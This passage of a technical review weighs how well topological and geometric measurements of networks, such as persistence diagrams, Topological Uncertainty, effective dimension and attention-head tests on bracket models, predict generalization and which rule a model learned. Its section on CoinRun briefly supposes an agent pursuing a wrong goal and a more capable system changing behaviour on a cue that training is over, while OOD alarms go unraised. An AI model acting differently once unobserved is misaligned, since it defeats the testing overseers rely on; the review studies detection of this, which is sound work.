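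Chen and colleagues' most relevant result concerns out-of-distribution accuracy. For six networks that predict the outcome of chemical reactions, SMAD had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the error on a separate set of experiments. Ordinary test error did nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.90 when calculated from the published figures. They also report that adding SMAD to a regression on ordinary error cut the prediction error from 0.135 to 0.020 when they left out one network at a time. But the regression without SMAD is an unusually poor baseline, since guessing the average of the other five networks would give an error of about 0.041. Almost all of the 0.135 comes from one network, which was trained without data augmentation. The regression with SMAD still has about half the error of guessing, but six networks are too few to establish much. On another chemistry benchmark, differences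 in SMAD did not significantly predict which of two architectures did better, while a plain measure of curvature did.

### A reported R² of 0.82

*Categorical Invariants of Learning Dynamics* (Tamim, 2025) has the largest reported effect of this kind. Across 50 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, total persistence around each network predicted the generalization gap with an R² of 0.82. The networks differed in learning rate, batch size, weight decay and data augmentation, and the analysis controlled for none of these. The paper notes that persistence rose with batch size.

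More seriously, the published code never uses the losses it records. It adds random noise to the trained weights 5,000 times and records the loss each time, but computes persistent homology from the distances between the noise vectors. The noise has the same distribution for every ResNet-18, so the resulting diagram contains no information about what the network learned.

The reported numbers don't fit the code either. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the noise vectors are all roughly 4,700 apart, and the 5,000 samples would give every network a total persistence above 20 million. Tamim, however, describes values below 20 as low and above 50 as high. The text instead describes sampling within a ball of radius 1, which would still give about 7,000. The fitted formula, gap = 0.12 − 0.034 × persistence, is also inconsistent with the results. At a persistence of 50 it gives a gap of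 −1.58, but the reported gap for such networks is 0.01. Because of these inconsistencies, the R² of 0.82 is not usable as evidence.

### Has the basin result held up in other models?

Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but had longer pretraining. These copies had barriers of similar size to BERT's but no clear clusters, and they did much better on lexical overlap. Training BERT's final layer before the rest of the network also removed most of the clustering. The two-basin pattern may therefore appear only in models whose pretraining did not determine which rule they learn during fine-tuning.

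Later studies measure connectivity more often than they test which rule a model has learned. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) reports no loss barriers between copies of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, when each copy was fine-tuned on a different single example per class. The comparison covered three pairs of copies on each of three datasets and measured only loss, so it doesn't show whether the copies followed the same rule.

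*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) describes regions around a trained model within which changing the weights leaves benchmark scores the same. In Llama and Qwen models, the region that preserves safe behaviour is as large as the one that preserves basic language ability. In Mistral it is much smaller, which suggests that Mistral may lose its safety training more easily when fine-tuned. However, each region surrounds a single model, and its size shows how robust a known behaviour is to changes in the weights. It doesn't reveal which of several possible rules the model has learned.

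The full BERT experiment used many seeds, measured loss barriers along straight lines between the models' weights, and tested the models on a diagnostic set that separates the candidate rules. No published study appears to have repeated it on current language models. Attention patterns have also predicted a learned rule in other small models, but the evidence for loss barriers still comes mainly from BERT and from images with planted shortcuts.

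## Can topology flag inputs unlike the training data?

Detecting an unfamiliar input is easier than identifying the rule a model has learned, because it doesn't require a guess about what the rule might be. An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score and flags the input when the score crosses a threshold. Studies of these detectors measure how well the scores separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A few also measure accuracy on the unfamiliar inputs, but none of the studies discussed here measured a model's goal.

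The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input is scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%. An AUC near 0% means the score separates the two groups almost perfectly but rates the familiar inputs as more unusual.

### Detectors that don't use topology

A topological detector has to compete with several methods that need little compute, all defined in *MM++* (2026). The simplest is confidence, the highest probability that a classifier assigns to any class. Energy is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw outputs, which the network later converts into probabilities. Raw outputs of 10 and 5 give the same confidence as 5 and 0, about 99.3%, but their energy scores are about 10 and 5. A low score suggests an unfamiliar input.

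Two other detectors use activations near the end of the network. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an input to the k-th closest training input. The Mahalanobis score is the distance to the average of the closest class, adjusted for the training data's spread in each direction.

Which of these detectors works best depends on the network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros Olivares, 2025) found that the features a network has learned largely determine how well detection works. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz) reports that Mahalanobis detectors are strong baselines, but that their performance can change substantially with pretraining data and fine-tuning. If a topological detector outperforms others on one network, that is therefore only weak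 evidence that it will do so on another.

### Topological Uncertainty, step by step

The best-known topological detector comes from Lacombe, Ike and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Uncertainty*. It works on a trained classifier and scores one input at a time:

1. Run the input through the network. For each layer, draw the same bipartite graph as for neural persistence, with connections only between units of neighbouring layers. The strength of each connection is now the absolute value of its weight times the activation of the unit it comes from.
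2. Add connections from strongest to weakest, and keep only those that merge two clusters. These form a maximum spanning tree, and their sorted strengths are the persistence diagram.
3. Do the same for the training inputs. For each predicted class, average the largest strengths, then the second largest, and so on, to get an average diagram.
4. Compare the new input's diagram with the average diagram of its predicted class. The distance is the square root of the mean squared difference between the two sorted lists.
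5. Average the distances over layers. A high score means that the input activates the network in an unusual way.

The small layer used earlier to explain neural persistence had connection strengths of 1 and 0.5 from its first input unit, and 0.8 and 0.1 from its second. If both units have an activation of 1, the tree keeps 1, 0.8 and 0.5. Suppose these values are also the average diagram for the class. A new input with activations of 0.5 and 2 changes the four strengths to 0.5, 0.25, 1.6 and 0.2, and the tree keeps 1.6, 0.5 and 0.25. These values differ from the average by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.25, so this layer contributes a distance of about 0.41.

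Neural persistence gives one number per network, whereas Topological Uncertainty gives one per input. Sorting discards the identity of the units, so an unfamiliar input that activates different units with similar strength could get a low score. The strengths also grow with the activations, so an input can get a high score just by producing larger activations.

### Results against confidence

Lacombe and colleagues compared the score only with the networks' confidence. They tested small networks trained on two collections of molecules, MUTAG and COX2, and an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The "fake" molecules are random graphs with about as many nodes and edges as the real ones.

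| Training data | Unfamiliar data | AUC, confidence | AUC, Topological Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | Fake molecules | 1.7% | 99.8% |
| MUTAG | COX2 | 31% | 100% |
| COX2 | Fake molecules | 1.4% | 99.9% |
| COX2 | MUTAG | 1.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | 54.9% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 58.3% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 27.6% | 65.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 32.6% | 57.3% |
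| CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | 31.8% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 27.2% | 88.2% |

Topological Uncertainty scores highest in every row, but the confidence baseline is sometimes worse than chance. An AUC of 1.7% means that the network was nearly always more confident about fake molecules than about real ones, so reversing the confidence score would have given 98.3%. Nobody would know to reverse it without examples of unfamiliar inputs, so Topological Uncertainty has a real advantage in not needing to be reversed. Still, reversed confidence would have beaten Topological Uncertainty on house numbers (72.4%) and textures (67.4%).

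Another comparison, for a network trained on MNIST and shown Fashion-MNIST, contains an error. The paper reports that confidence has a false positive rate of 0% at a true positive rate of 95%, and an AUC of 64%. The first result implies an AUC of at least 95%, so the two results can't both be right.

Two experiments also measured accuracy. In one, the team flipped up to 500 of the 784 pixels in MNIST images. As accuracy fell, Topological Uncertainty rose, while confidence stayed close to 100%. In the other, they blurred the images, and confidence fell along with accuracy.

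In the other, they trained 45 networks, each to distinguish one pair of digits, and used the score to choose which networks to use on unlabelled images of a given pair. The five networks with the lowest average scores were 14.8 percentage points more accurate than the five with the highest. Choosing by confidence gave a difference of 6.6 points, and a perfect method would have given about 50. This is modest evidence that the score can help predict accuracy on new data, though the networks faced a large and obvious change, with digits from a task they had never been trained on.

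### The same graphs without the topology

*MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2023), which shares four authors with Topological Uncertainty, uses the same kind of graph but skips the spanning tree. It compares each connection strength in a layer with its average for each class, which preserves the identity of the units. The paper reports that this method detects shifts in batches of images better than the classifier's output probabilities do, often by a wide margin.

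Girrbach and colleagues tested both methods on images from three datasets with four kinds of corruption, measuring how often a statistical test could tell a corrupted batch from a clean one. With 100 images per batch, Topological Uncertainty did better than the output probabilities in only five of the 12 combinations of dataset and corruption, and better than MAGDiff in three. On MNIST images with Gaussian noise, it detected 37% of shifts, compared with 51% for MAGDiff and 65% for the output probabilities. MAGDiff used only the last layer, so comparing the two methods doesn't isolate the effect of topology, but the comparison provides no evidence that the spanning tree helps.

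The path-following replacement for neural persistence, adapted to use activations, did best in eight of the 12 combinations and detected 79% of the shifts in the MNIST example. Part of this gain doesn't require following paths, since standardizing the values in each layer was enough to raise the original method from 37% to 75%. Following paths without standardizing raised it to 68%. The main comparison leaves out subtler changes, such as rotation and zoom, which the new method was worse at detecting than its rivals.

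### Structure and meaning

The most informative comparison on text used BERT's attention maps, which record how strongly the model links each word to every other word. In *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models*, Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons (2023) turned each of BERT's 144 maps into a graph, with strongly linked words close together. They summarized each graph's clusters, loops and higher-dimensional holes by persistent entropy and two measures of the persistence diagram's size. Their baseline was BERT's standard embedding of the whole text, a list of numbers representing its content. They ran the same nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis detectors on both sets of features.

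The familiar data were HuffPost items on politics and entertainment. The table shows AUCs for the fine-tuned model with the nearest-neighbour detector.

| Unfamiliar text | Topological features | Standard embedding |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 95.8% | 77.1% |
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 55.1% | 94.7% |
| HuffPost business news | 57.0% | 88.4% |

The topological features easily picked out rambling film reviews but did little better than chance on news. Pollano and colleagues explain that these features capture a text's flow and grammar, not its meaning. The embedding has the opposite weakness and tended to confuse film reviews with entertainment news about films.

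Text length could explain part of the topological method's advantage. A longer text produces more bars, so persistent entropy can rise with length even if the structure is otherwise similar. According to the paper, the news items that the method failed to detect were similar in length to the familiar ones. A detector that only counted words would have been a useful control.

A similar pattern appears in images. *TopoAD* (2026) applies 32 decreasing thresholds to each activation map in a ResNet-18 classifier. It calculates the Euler characteristic of the region above each threshold, which is the number of connected pieces minus the number of holes. This takes much less computation than persistent homology. A small network then combines the resulting curves with the energy score.

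For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the best version had an AUC of 90.0% on textures, compared with 87.7% for nearest neighbour, 82.5% for Mahalanobis and 81.6% for confidence. It scored below nearest neighbour on house numbers (87.0% to 88.8%) and flowers (89.2% to 90.4%). Confidence did far better on textures here than in Lacombe and colleagues' study, where it scored 32.6%, but the two studies used different CIFAR-10 networks and prepared the images differently.

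Topology's advantage on textures is small, and the comparison is biased in its favour. *TopoAD* trained its detector to distinguish CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, so the detector was trained on examples of unfamiliar images, which the nearest-neighbour, Mahalanobis and confidence scores don't use. Training the same small network on each layer's average activation instead would show how much the Euler characteristic contributes.

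### Alarms for whole batches

Some methods can only detect whether a collection of inputs has changed. *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yeh and Yang, 2025) extended Topological Uncertainty to Bayesian networks, which learn a range of plausible values for each weight. Yeh and Yang drew 30 versions of the network and measured how much each input's diagram varied between them. They then tested whether these variances had the same distribution in two datasets.

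In the study's table, all nine mismatched pairs of datasets differ significantly and none of the three matched pairs does, though one comes close (p = 0.053). The text contradicts the table on one mismatched pair, saying that the test failed to distinguish CIFAR-10 from house numbers. The study did not compare the method with any standard detector, and these datasets are so different that most detectors might have told them apart.

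A batch of inputs can also form a point cloud, with one point per input. Yang's *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams* compares eight topological features with six conventional detectors on language model embeddings. In one scenario, the arrangement of the embeddings changed but their average stayed exactly the same. The Wasserstein distance between H0 diagrams had an AUC of 85.8%, compared with 78.2% for the best conventional detector. This distance uses only clusters, so it mainly compares how closely packed two batches are. Conventional detectors did better when the mix of subtopics changed, and no method did well on changes in style.

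*How fine a change can moments see?* (2026) fixed its criteria for success before running a similar test. In 384-dimensional embeddings of newsgroup posts, loops were indistinguishable from those in random Gaussian data with the same covariance (spread and correlations). They stood out only after the embeddings were reduced to about eight dimensions. In a simulated attack that left the covariance unchanged, total persistence scored 1.00, 0.93 and 1.00 in three settings. But kurtosis, a simple statistic that reflects how often extreme values occur, scored 1.00 in all three, and the nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis detectors also caught the attack.

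### A new situation and a wrong goal

Even a perfect detector of inputs unlike the training data wouldn't show which agent has the intended goal. If the coin appears in the middle of a CoinRun level, the detector correctly flags the level for both the coin-seeking agent, which collects the coin, and the right-running agent, which runs past it. A score based on each agent's own activations only measures how far they are from that agent's usual activations, and that distance could be the same for both agents.

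An agent can also pursue the wrong goal without its inputs being flagged as unusual. The agent that runs right already did so on every training level, where all the inputs were familiar by definition. After the coin moves, any frame that doesn't show it could exactly match a training frame. A more capable system might change its behaviour because of a small cue, such as a date that indicates training is over. That cue might barely affect a score averaged over a whole network or batch.

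Conversely, repainting the walls of every level could trigger constant alarms while a coin-seeking agent kept collecting coins. Similarly, one of the digit networks of Lacombe and colleagues had learned only to tell 7s from 4s, but it still classified images of 0s and 1s with about 75% accuracy. They stress that their score isn't guaranteed to be linked to accuracy without further assumptions about the data. Arnal and colleagues add that a shift can matter even if accuracy barely changes, because it may mean that an assumption about the deployment conditions is wrong.

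### What an alarm could still be used for

A developer could use a detector of unfamiliar inputs to hand control to a person or a simpler, safer program when the situation is new. This would limit the damage from a wrong goal that affects behavior only then, even if nobody knew what the goal was. But false alarms could make this impractical. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs would raise 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones among 100,000 inputs.

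An alarm can also show where existing tests of a system's behaviour no longer apply. If an agent has behaved well in 10,000 test levels but a new level looks unlike all of them, the tests are weak evidence of how it will behave there.

The most promising use of a topological detector may be choosing what to test and train on next. Langosco and colleagues could improve their agent by varying the coin's position during training, but only because they already knew that the position was the problem. A detector that flagged levels with misplaced coins could have pointed them to such cases without that knowledge. They would still have had to watch the agent and judge whether it was pursuing the right goal. Such a detector would need to pick up small but meaningful changes, such as a moved coin, but the topological features tested so far have done best on large changes in texture, noise or sentence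 structure.

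## Can measurements on familiar data forecast behaviour on new data?

A forecast would use measurements on data like the training data to predict how a model will behave on other data, whereas a detector of unusual inputs can only react once such an input arrives. Two recent studies attempt such forecasts more directly than most topological work does, but neither uses persistent homology or measures a goal. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) uses geometric measures of activations to predict accuracy on new kinds of image. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses attention patterns to predict which of two rules a small model has learned.

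### How much a class varies inside the network

Chou and colleagues look at the last layer of activations before an image classifier's output. Each image gives one point, so the images of one class form a cloud. To see how easily the clouds can be told apart, we can project them onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions and check whether a flat boundary still separates them. The critical dimension, N, is the smallest number of dimensions at which this works at least half the time. It breaks down as

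N = P·D / (Ψ·(1 + 1/R²)),

where P is the number of classes and R is the effective radius, which is roughly how widely a class spreads compared with the distance between class centres. D and Ψ are the two measures that Chou and colleagues use for their forecasts.

D, the effective dimension, counts the directions in which a class varies, with most weight on the points that constrain the boundary between classes. It is about 1 for a class spread along a line segment and about 2 for one spread over a disc. It is unrelated to the fractal dimension of a training path. Ψ, the effective utility, is the share of N that comes from variation within the classes, so it falls to zero if every class shrinks to a single point. A low Ψ therefore means that the network has compressed its classes more than was needed to separate them.

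With two classes, R = 1, Ψ = 0.9 and D = 10, N is 11.1. Halving D to 5 halves N to 5.6, so a lower effective dimension makes the familiar classes easier to separate. Chou and colleagues predict that it makes new classes harder to separate, because a network that treats all cats as nearly identical may have discarded the features that distinguish a lynx from a tiger. They call this overspecialization. The prediction applies only to trained networks with similar accuracy, since untrained networks also have a high dimension and generalize badly.

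### CIFAR-10 networks tested on new classes

To test this, they trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, using four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay, three random seeds and two optimizers. Every network correctly classified more than 99% of its training images and between 88% and 95% of the test images.

The new data came mainly from CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes don't overlap with those of CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 classifier has no output for CIFAR-100 classes such as "castle", so the researchers froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its activations, using labelled CIFAR-100 images. This test measures how useful the learned features are for a new task, but not what the original network would do with an unfamiliar image.

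The table gives correlations with accuracy on the new classes for networks trained with one of the optimizers. The correlations come from a conference poster by Chou and colleagues.

| Network | Ordinary test accuracy | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| VGG | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| MobileNet | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Effective dimension predicted better than ordinary accuracy for every network. Accuracy was also inconsistent, with a strongly negative correlation in several other settings (as low as −0.96), so a developer would not know in advance whether a higher test score was a good or bad sign. The correlation with effective dimension was positive in all 16 settings on the poster.

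A simpler measure, the participation ratio, sometimes did almost as well. It is the square of the sum of a class's variances along its main directions, divided by the sum of their squares. Two equal variances give 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give 1.22. Its correlation was 0.91 for MobileNet and 0.89 for DenseNet121, but only 0.24 for VGG and 0.20 for EfficientNetB0. Weighting the points near the boundary therefore seems to help for some networks.

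The sweep does not rule out the confounders that undermined the fractal dimension of training paths as a predictor, because it deliberately varied learning rate and weight decay, and the published correlations don't control for them.

### Predicting which published weights transfer better

Chou and colleagues then tested the forecast on networks that other people had trained. The PyTorch software library offers 20 image classifiers with two sets of weights each, v1 and v2, and v2 always has the higher accuracy on ImageNet. For each pair, the researchers measured effective dimension and utility on ImageNet images. If both were clearly higher for one set, they predicted that set would do better on nine other datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. Otherwise they made no prediction.

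One of the smaller RegNet networks behaved as the researchers had hoped. Its v2 weights had higher ImageNet accuracy than its v1 weights (79.7% compared with 77.0%) but a lower effective dimension (9.19 compared with 11.35). A linear classifier trained on the v2 activations recognized only 40.5% of car models, compared with 54.0% for v1.

Across the 14 pairs in the paper's table, the forecast was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. The paper compares this with 37% for choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy. But that rule always picks v2, so always picking v1 would have been right about 63% of the time. That is a fairer baseline, and it is even higher when calculated on the same 14 pairs.

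| Method | Pairs | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Higher ImageNet accuracy (always v2) | All 20 | 37% |
| Always v1 | All 20 | 63% |
| Effective dimension and utility | 14 | 92 of 126 (73%) |
| Always v1 | The same 14 | 85 of 126 (67%) |

The forecast was v1 for 13 of the 14 pairs, so it differed from always choosing v1 on only one pair, a WideResNet. For that pair the forecast was v2, which was correct on eight of nine datasets, and this accounts for its entire advantage over always choosing v1. The poster adds a fifteenth pair, for which the forecast was again v1 and was correct on five of nine datasets. With that pair included, overall accuracy is 72% for the forecast and 67% for always choosing v1.

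These results still give some support to the method. Knowing to choose v1 every time would have required testing the weights, whereas the direction of the geometric forecast came from the CIFAR-10 experiments. The method also made no prediction for five pairs, and these tended to have no clear winner, with v1 winning only about half of the comparisons.

However, each pair received one prediction that counted nine times, so the 126 comparisons amount to far fewer independent tests. Many of the v2 weights also came from newer training recipes with similar changes, such as stronger data augmentation. These changes could both lower the effective dimension and make the features less useful elsewhere, without one effect causing the other.

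Other measures, alone or in pairs, scored between 62% and 76%, and some did slightly better than effective dimension and utility. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, warn that several geometric explanations can fit the same pattern of failures, and that a geometric argument predicts only as well as the specific quantity it relies on. These results support the broad claim that compressed classes transfer badly more than they support any particular measure of compression.

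### Where the geometric forecast failed

The forecast was right on only one of nine datasets for the largest vision transformer and four of nine for the second largest. The second largest had the biggest drop in effective dimension of any pair, from 9.56 to 6.49, so these weren't borderline cases. The v2 weights of these two models had the highest ImageNet accuracy in the comparison, at about 88%. Because the method fails on the most capable models tested, it is a poor basis for forecasts about more capable ones, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

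It also failed when the classes stayed the same and only the image quality changed. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, fog or compression, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though it did not always work. Miller and colleagues likewise found that accuracy under many shifts rises in line with ordinary accuracy.

Chou and colleagues hypothesize that a low effective dimension means a network relies on a few shortcuts, such as recognizing cows by the grass behind them. They didn't plant a shortcut in their experiments or check which features the networks used, so their results concern how well features transfer, not which rule a network follows.

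### Two rules for brackets

Li and colleagues tested directly which rule models had learned. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets, and built the training data so that two rules always gave the same answer. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

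| String | Opening minus closing, after each bracket | Counting rule | Nesting rule | In training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0 | Accept | Accept | Yes |
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | Reject | Reject | Yes |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | Accept | Reject | No |

In the last string, the third bracket closes a bracket that was never opened. Li and colleagues kept all such strings out of training and tested on 1,000 of them. A model that counts brackets accepts all 1,000, and one that checks nesting rejects them all.

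The models had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay. Each combination was trained from 15 random starts. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they differed greatly on the test. Sixty-six accepted every string, while 28 rejected at least 90%, including three that rejected all of them. Many of the others fell in between, especially among the three-layer models, so saying that a model follows the nesting rule is often an approximation.

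### Attention heads that track nesting

An attention head is a part of a transformer that gives each input position a weight, which controls how much information the head takes from that position. Li and colleagues examined these weights at the end of the string, where the model makes its decision. They call a position a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones by that point. In `()))`, the third and fourth positions are violations.

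A head tracks violations in a string if its weights on the violations are all above some threshold and its weights on the other positions are all below it, or the reverse. Weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.35 and 0.4 on the four brackets of `()))` would qualify. A hierarchical head is one that does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions. Heads can be classified this way using only familiar strings.

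Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the test strings. Lacking such a head was less informative, because about a third of the models that rejected more than half had none. One-layer models never had hierarchical heads and never learned the nesting rule.

### What the heads add to the training settings

Depth and weight decay strongly affect which rule a model learns, so hierarchical heads could merely reflect these settings. The revised paper tests this by comparing how well three predictors tell nesting models from the rest: the presence of a hierarchical head; a statistical model trained on five general properties of attention, such as how much of it falls on the last tenth of the string; and a predictor that uses only depth, number of heads and weight decay. The table gives the AUC for each.

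| Predictor | Random split of all models | Models with the same depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention properties | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

On a random split, knowing how each model was trained allowed better predictions of its rule than measurements of its internals did, partly because many of the training settings nearly determine the outcome. For example, no one-layer model learned to check nesting, while every two-layer model with the strongest weight decay did.

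The other column compares models within one combination of depth and weight decay that the predictors had not been fitted on. The settings are bound to predict badly there, since only the number of heads still varies and it has no significant effect. Hierarchical heads still score 0.73, compared with the 0.5 expected from guessing. Depth and weight decay can't explain that result, because all the models being compared share them. Most of the topological studies lack this kind of control. The signal is moderate, though, and only six of the nine combinations contained both kinds of model and could be scored.

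The two internal predictors also require different prior knowledge. Identifying a hierarchical head requires knowing that the model might be checking nesting. The five attention properties don't refer to brackets, but fitting a predictor to them required other models whose rule was already known.

### The same test with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 larger transformers that turn statements into questions. The models differed essentially only in their random seeds. In the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different questions for a sentence like "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first rule moves "doesn't" and the second moves "does".

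The predictive pattern was an attention head in the first three layers that puts more than a fifth of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule, and these made up 85% of all the models that did, which implies that about 53 of the 79 models followed the rule. Predicting the main-clause rule for every model would therefore be right for 67% of them, compared with about 72% when predicting it only for models with such a head. The AUC of 0.76 from a separate analysis is not directly comparable, because that analysis used a slightly different definition of which models follow the rule.

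### A head can predict a rule and work against it

Li and colleagues tested whether hierarchical heads produce the nesting rule by forcing all the heads in each bracket model to spread their attention evenly. This stops any head from tracking violations but leaves the rest of the model intact. If the hierarchical heads implement the rule, the models should then reject fewer of the test strings.

The result depended on the kind of head. Violation-detecting heads always attend most to violations, and models with these heads did reject fewer strings after the change. The more common sign-matching heads attend to violations only if the string ends on one, and otherwise attend to the positions that obey the rule. Every test string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so none ends on a violation, and sign-matching heads attend away from the evidence for rejecting it. Models with these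 heads rejected more strings after the change, so their attention patterns had been suppressing the rule that those patterns predict.

This result comes from sorting heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar test strings. A quarter of the heads that looked sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the test. When the researchers instead sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, spreading attention evenly tended to reduce rejections for both kinds of head. Familiar data alone therefore couldn't have shown which heads were suppressing the rule. On familiar strings, spreading attention evenly lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and the accuracy a model lost there correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on the test.

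In the question-forming models, a similar intervention on the predictive heads had almost no effect on either familiar or unfamiliar sentences. Li and colleagues therefore present the suppression in the bracket models as proof that such a case can occur, not as a general pattern. They suggest that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning the nesting rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

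Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) used the bracket task in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* to argue that observation alone can predict behaviour on new data, and the later results support this. A topological summary could likewise be a useful warning sign even if the shape it measures has no effect on behaviour.

But a predictor that isn't a cause is less reliable. If the sign-matching heads are a side effect, a different training method might produce the nesting rule without them. Disabling the heads to remove the nesting rule would also be a mistake, because it would strengthen the rule.

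### A heuristic that was dormant on familiar data

Eighteen bracket models followed neither of the intended rules on the test. They accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise, so they accepted `())(` and rejected `)()(`. They can't have relied on this heuristic for familiar strings, where they scored at least 99%. The heuristic would score only about 75% there, because it accepts every string that should be accepted but rejects only half of those that should be rejected.

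All 18 were among the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay. Every one-layer model trained with weight decay learned to count. Many of the one-layer models that ended up counting also seem to have gone through a first-symbol phase earlier in training, and copies saved during that period did classify unfamiliar strings almost entirely by the first bracket.

Li and colleagues propose that the models learn the heuristic early, then learn something better that overrides it on familiar strings. Weight decay gradually removes parts of the network that are no longer needed to fit the training data. Without weight decay, the old mechanism remains and determines the model's output on unfamiliar strings. This explanation fits the evidence, although they didn't locate the mechanism inside a model.

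The first-symbol models show that a list of rules that fit the training data may omit the one a model follows on new data. A hierarchical-head test would correctly show that these models don't check nesting, and an observer would probably conclude that they count. The researchers discovered the heuristic by grouping models according to their answers on the test strings, which is possible only when such strings are available. Similarly, an agent might learn a crude goal early in training, appear to replace it, and return to it in a new situation.

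### Many models alike in training and different outside it

Both studies compare many models that perform almost equally well on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. Juneja and colleagues used the same approach for the BERT copies whose basins separated two heuristics. This approach suits the question because accuracy on familiar data, though it predicts much else, can't explain large differences between models that score about the same, so any predictor that works must be using other information.

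Such an experiment needs an outcome that separates the candidate behaviours and a predictor that uses only familiar data. It also needs several models trained with identical settings, because otherwise differences in learning rate or depth could explain a successful prediction. Li and colleagues had 15 random starts for each full combination of settings. Chou and colleagues had three, which is too few for a comparison within one combination. Their pairs of published weights also differed in many ways at once.

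The method requires more computation for larger models. Training the bracket models, together with some networks of an older design for comparison, took about 25 hours on one modern graphics processor. Training a large language model 15 times would be prohibitively expensive. Li and colleagues also expect the method to become harder at scale, because random variation and individual heads both matter less in larger models.

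A predictor developed on such a population may not carry over to a single model. An effective dimension of 10 is hard to interpret on its own, because the values vary between architectures and the forecast compares two sets of weights for the same network. Researchers can, however, check a single model for a hierarchical head. Li and colleagues have released their bracket models, so researchers could also test whether topological summaries of their activations predict the rule within one combination of settings. Success would still concern a classifier's rule rather than what an agent pursues, which work on maze agents has tried to predict.

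### Forecasts for a single model

Another approach compares inputs instead of models. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predict which combinations of familiar concepts a language model will get wrong. They represent each concept by one or more directions in the model's activations. If the directions for two concepts are close together, the model may confuse them when it has to use both.

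To compute their measure, compositional interference, they add up the absolute cosines of the angles between each direction and the others, divide each sum by the total number of directions, and keep the largest result. Two concepts with directions at right angles score 0, and two at 60 degrees score 0.25.

Small models trained to carry out commands such as "jump twice" were less accurate on combinations with higher interference. Related measurements predicted errors in answering multi-step questions and in recalling facts in different languages. For a fact in Spanish, the researchers took the fact's direction from the English version of the prompt and the directions for Spanish from other Spanish text, so they didn't need to run the model on the combination itself. But they used a validation set to choose which layer to measure, so the method still depends on some test results.

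These forecasts concern accuracy, and the errors are failures of capability, not of goals. But the method identifies situations worth testing before anyone has written a test for them, which could also help find cases where two possible goals diverge.

In *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also study new combinations of familiar parts. They measure how consistently a network's internal activity responds when one part of the input changes, and prove that a high score on training data limits how much worse the network does on new combinations. Unlike the bounds for training paths, this bound extends beyond the training distribution because it assumes that new inputs consist of familiar parts, so it would not cover a situation with a new element.

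Other methods measure a model's internals but need data from the new situation. In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose two measures of the internal circuits of vision transformers, and report that both correlate with generalization better than existing measures. One compares models on the target data before deployment, and the other tracks a deployed model under different shifts. Such measures may be practical when new data is easy to collect, but they can't provide a warning about conditions nobody has sampled.

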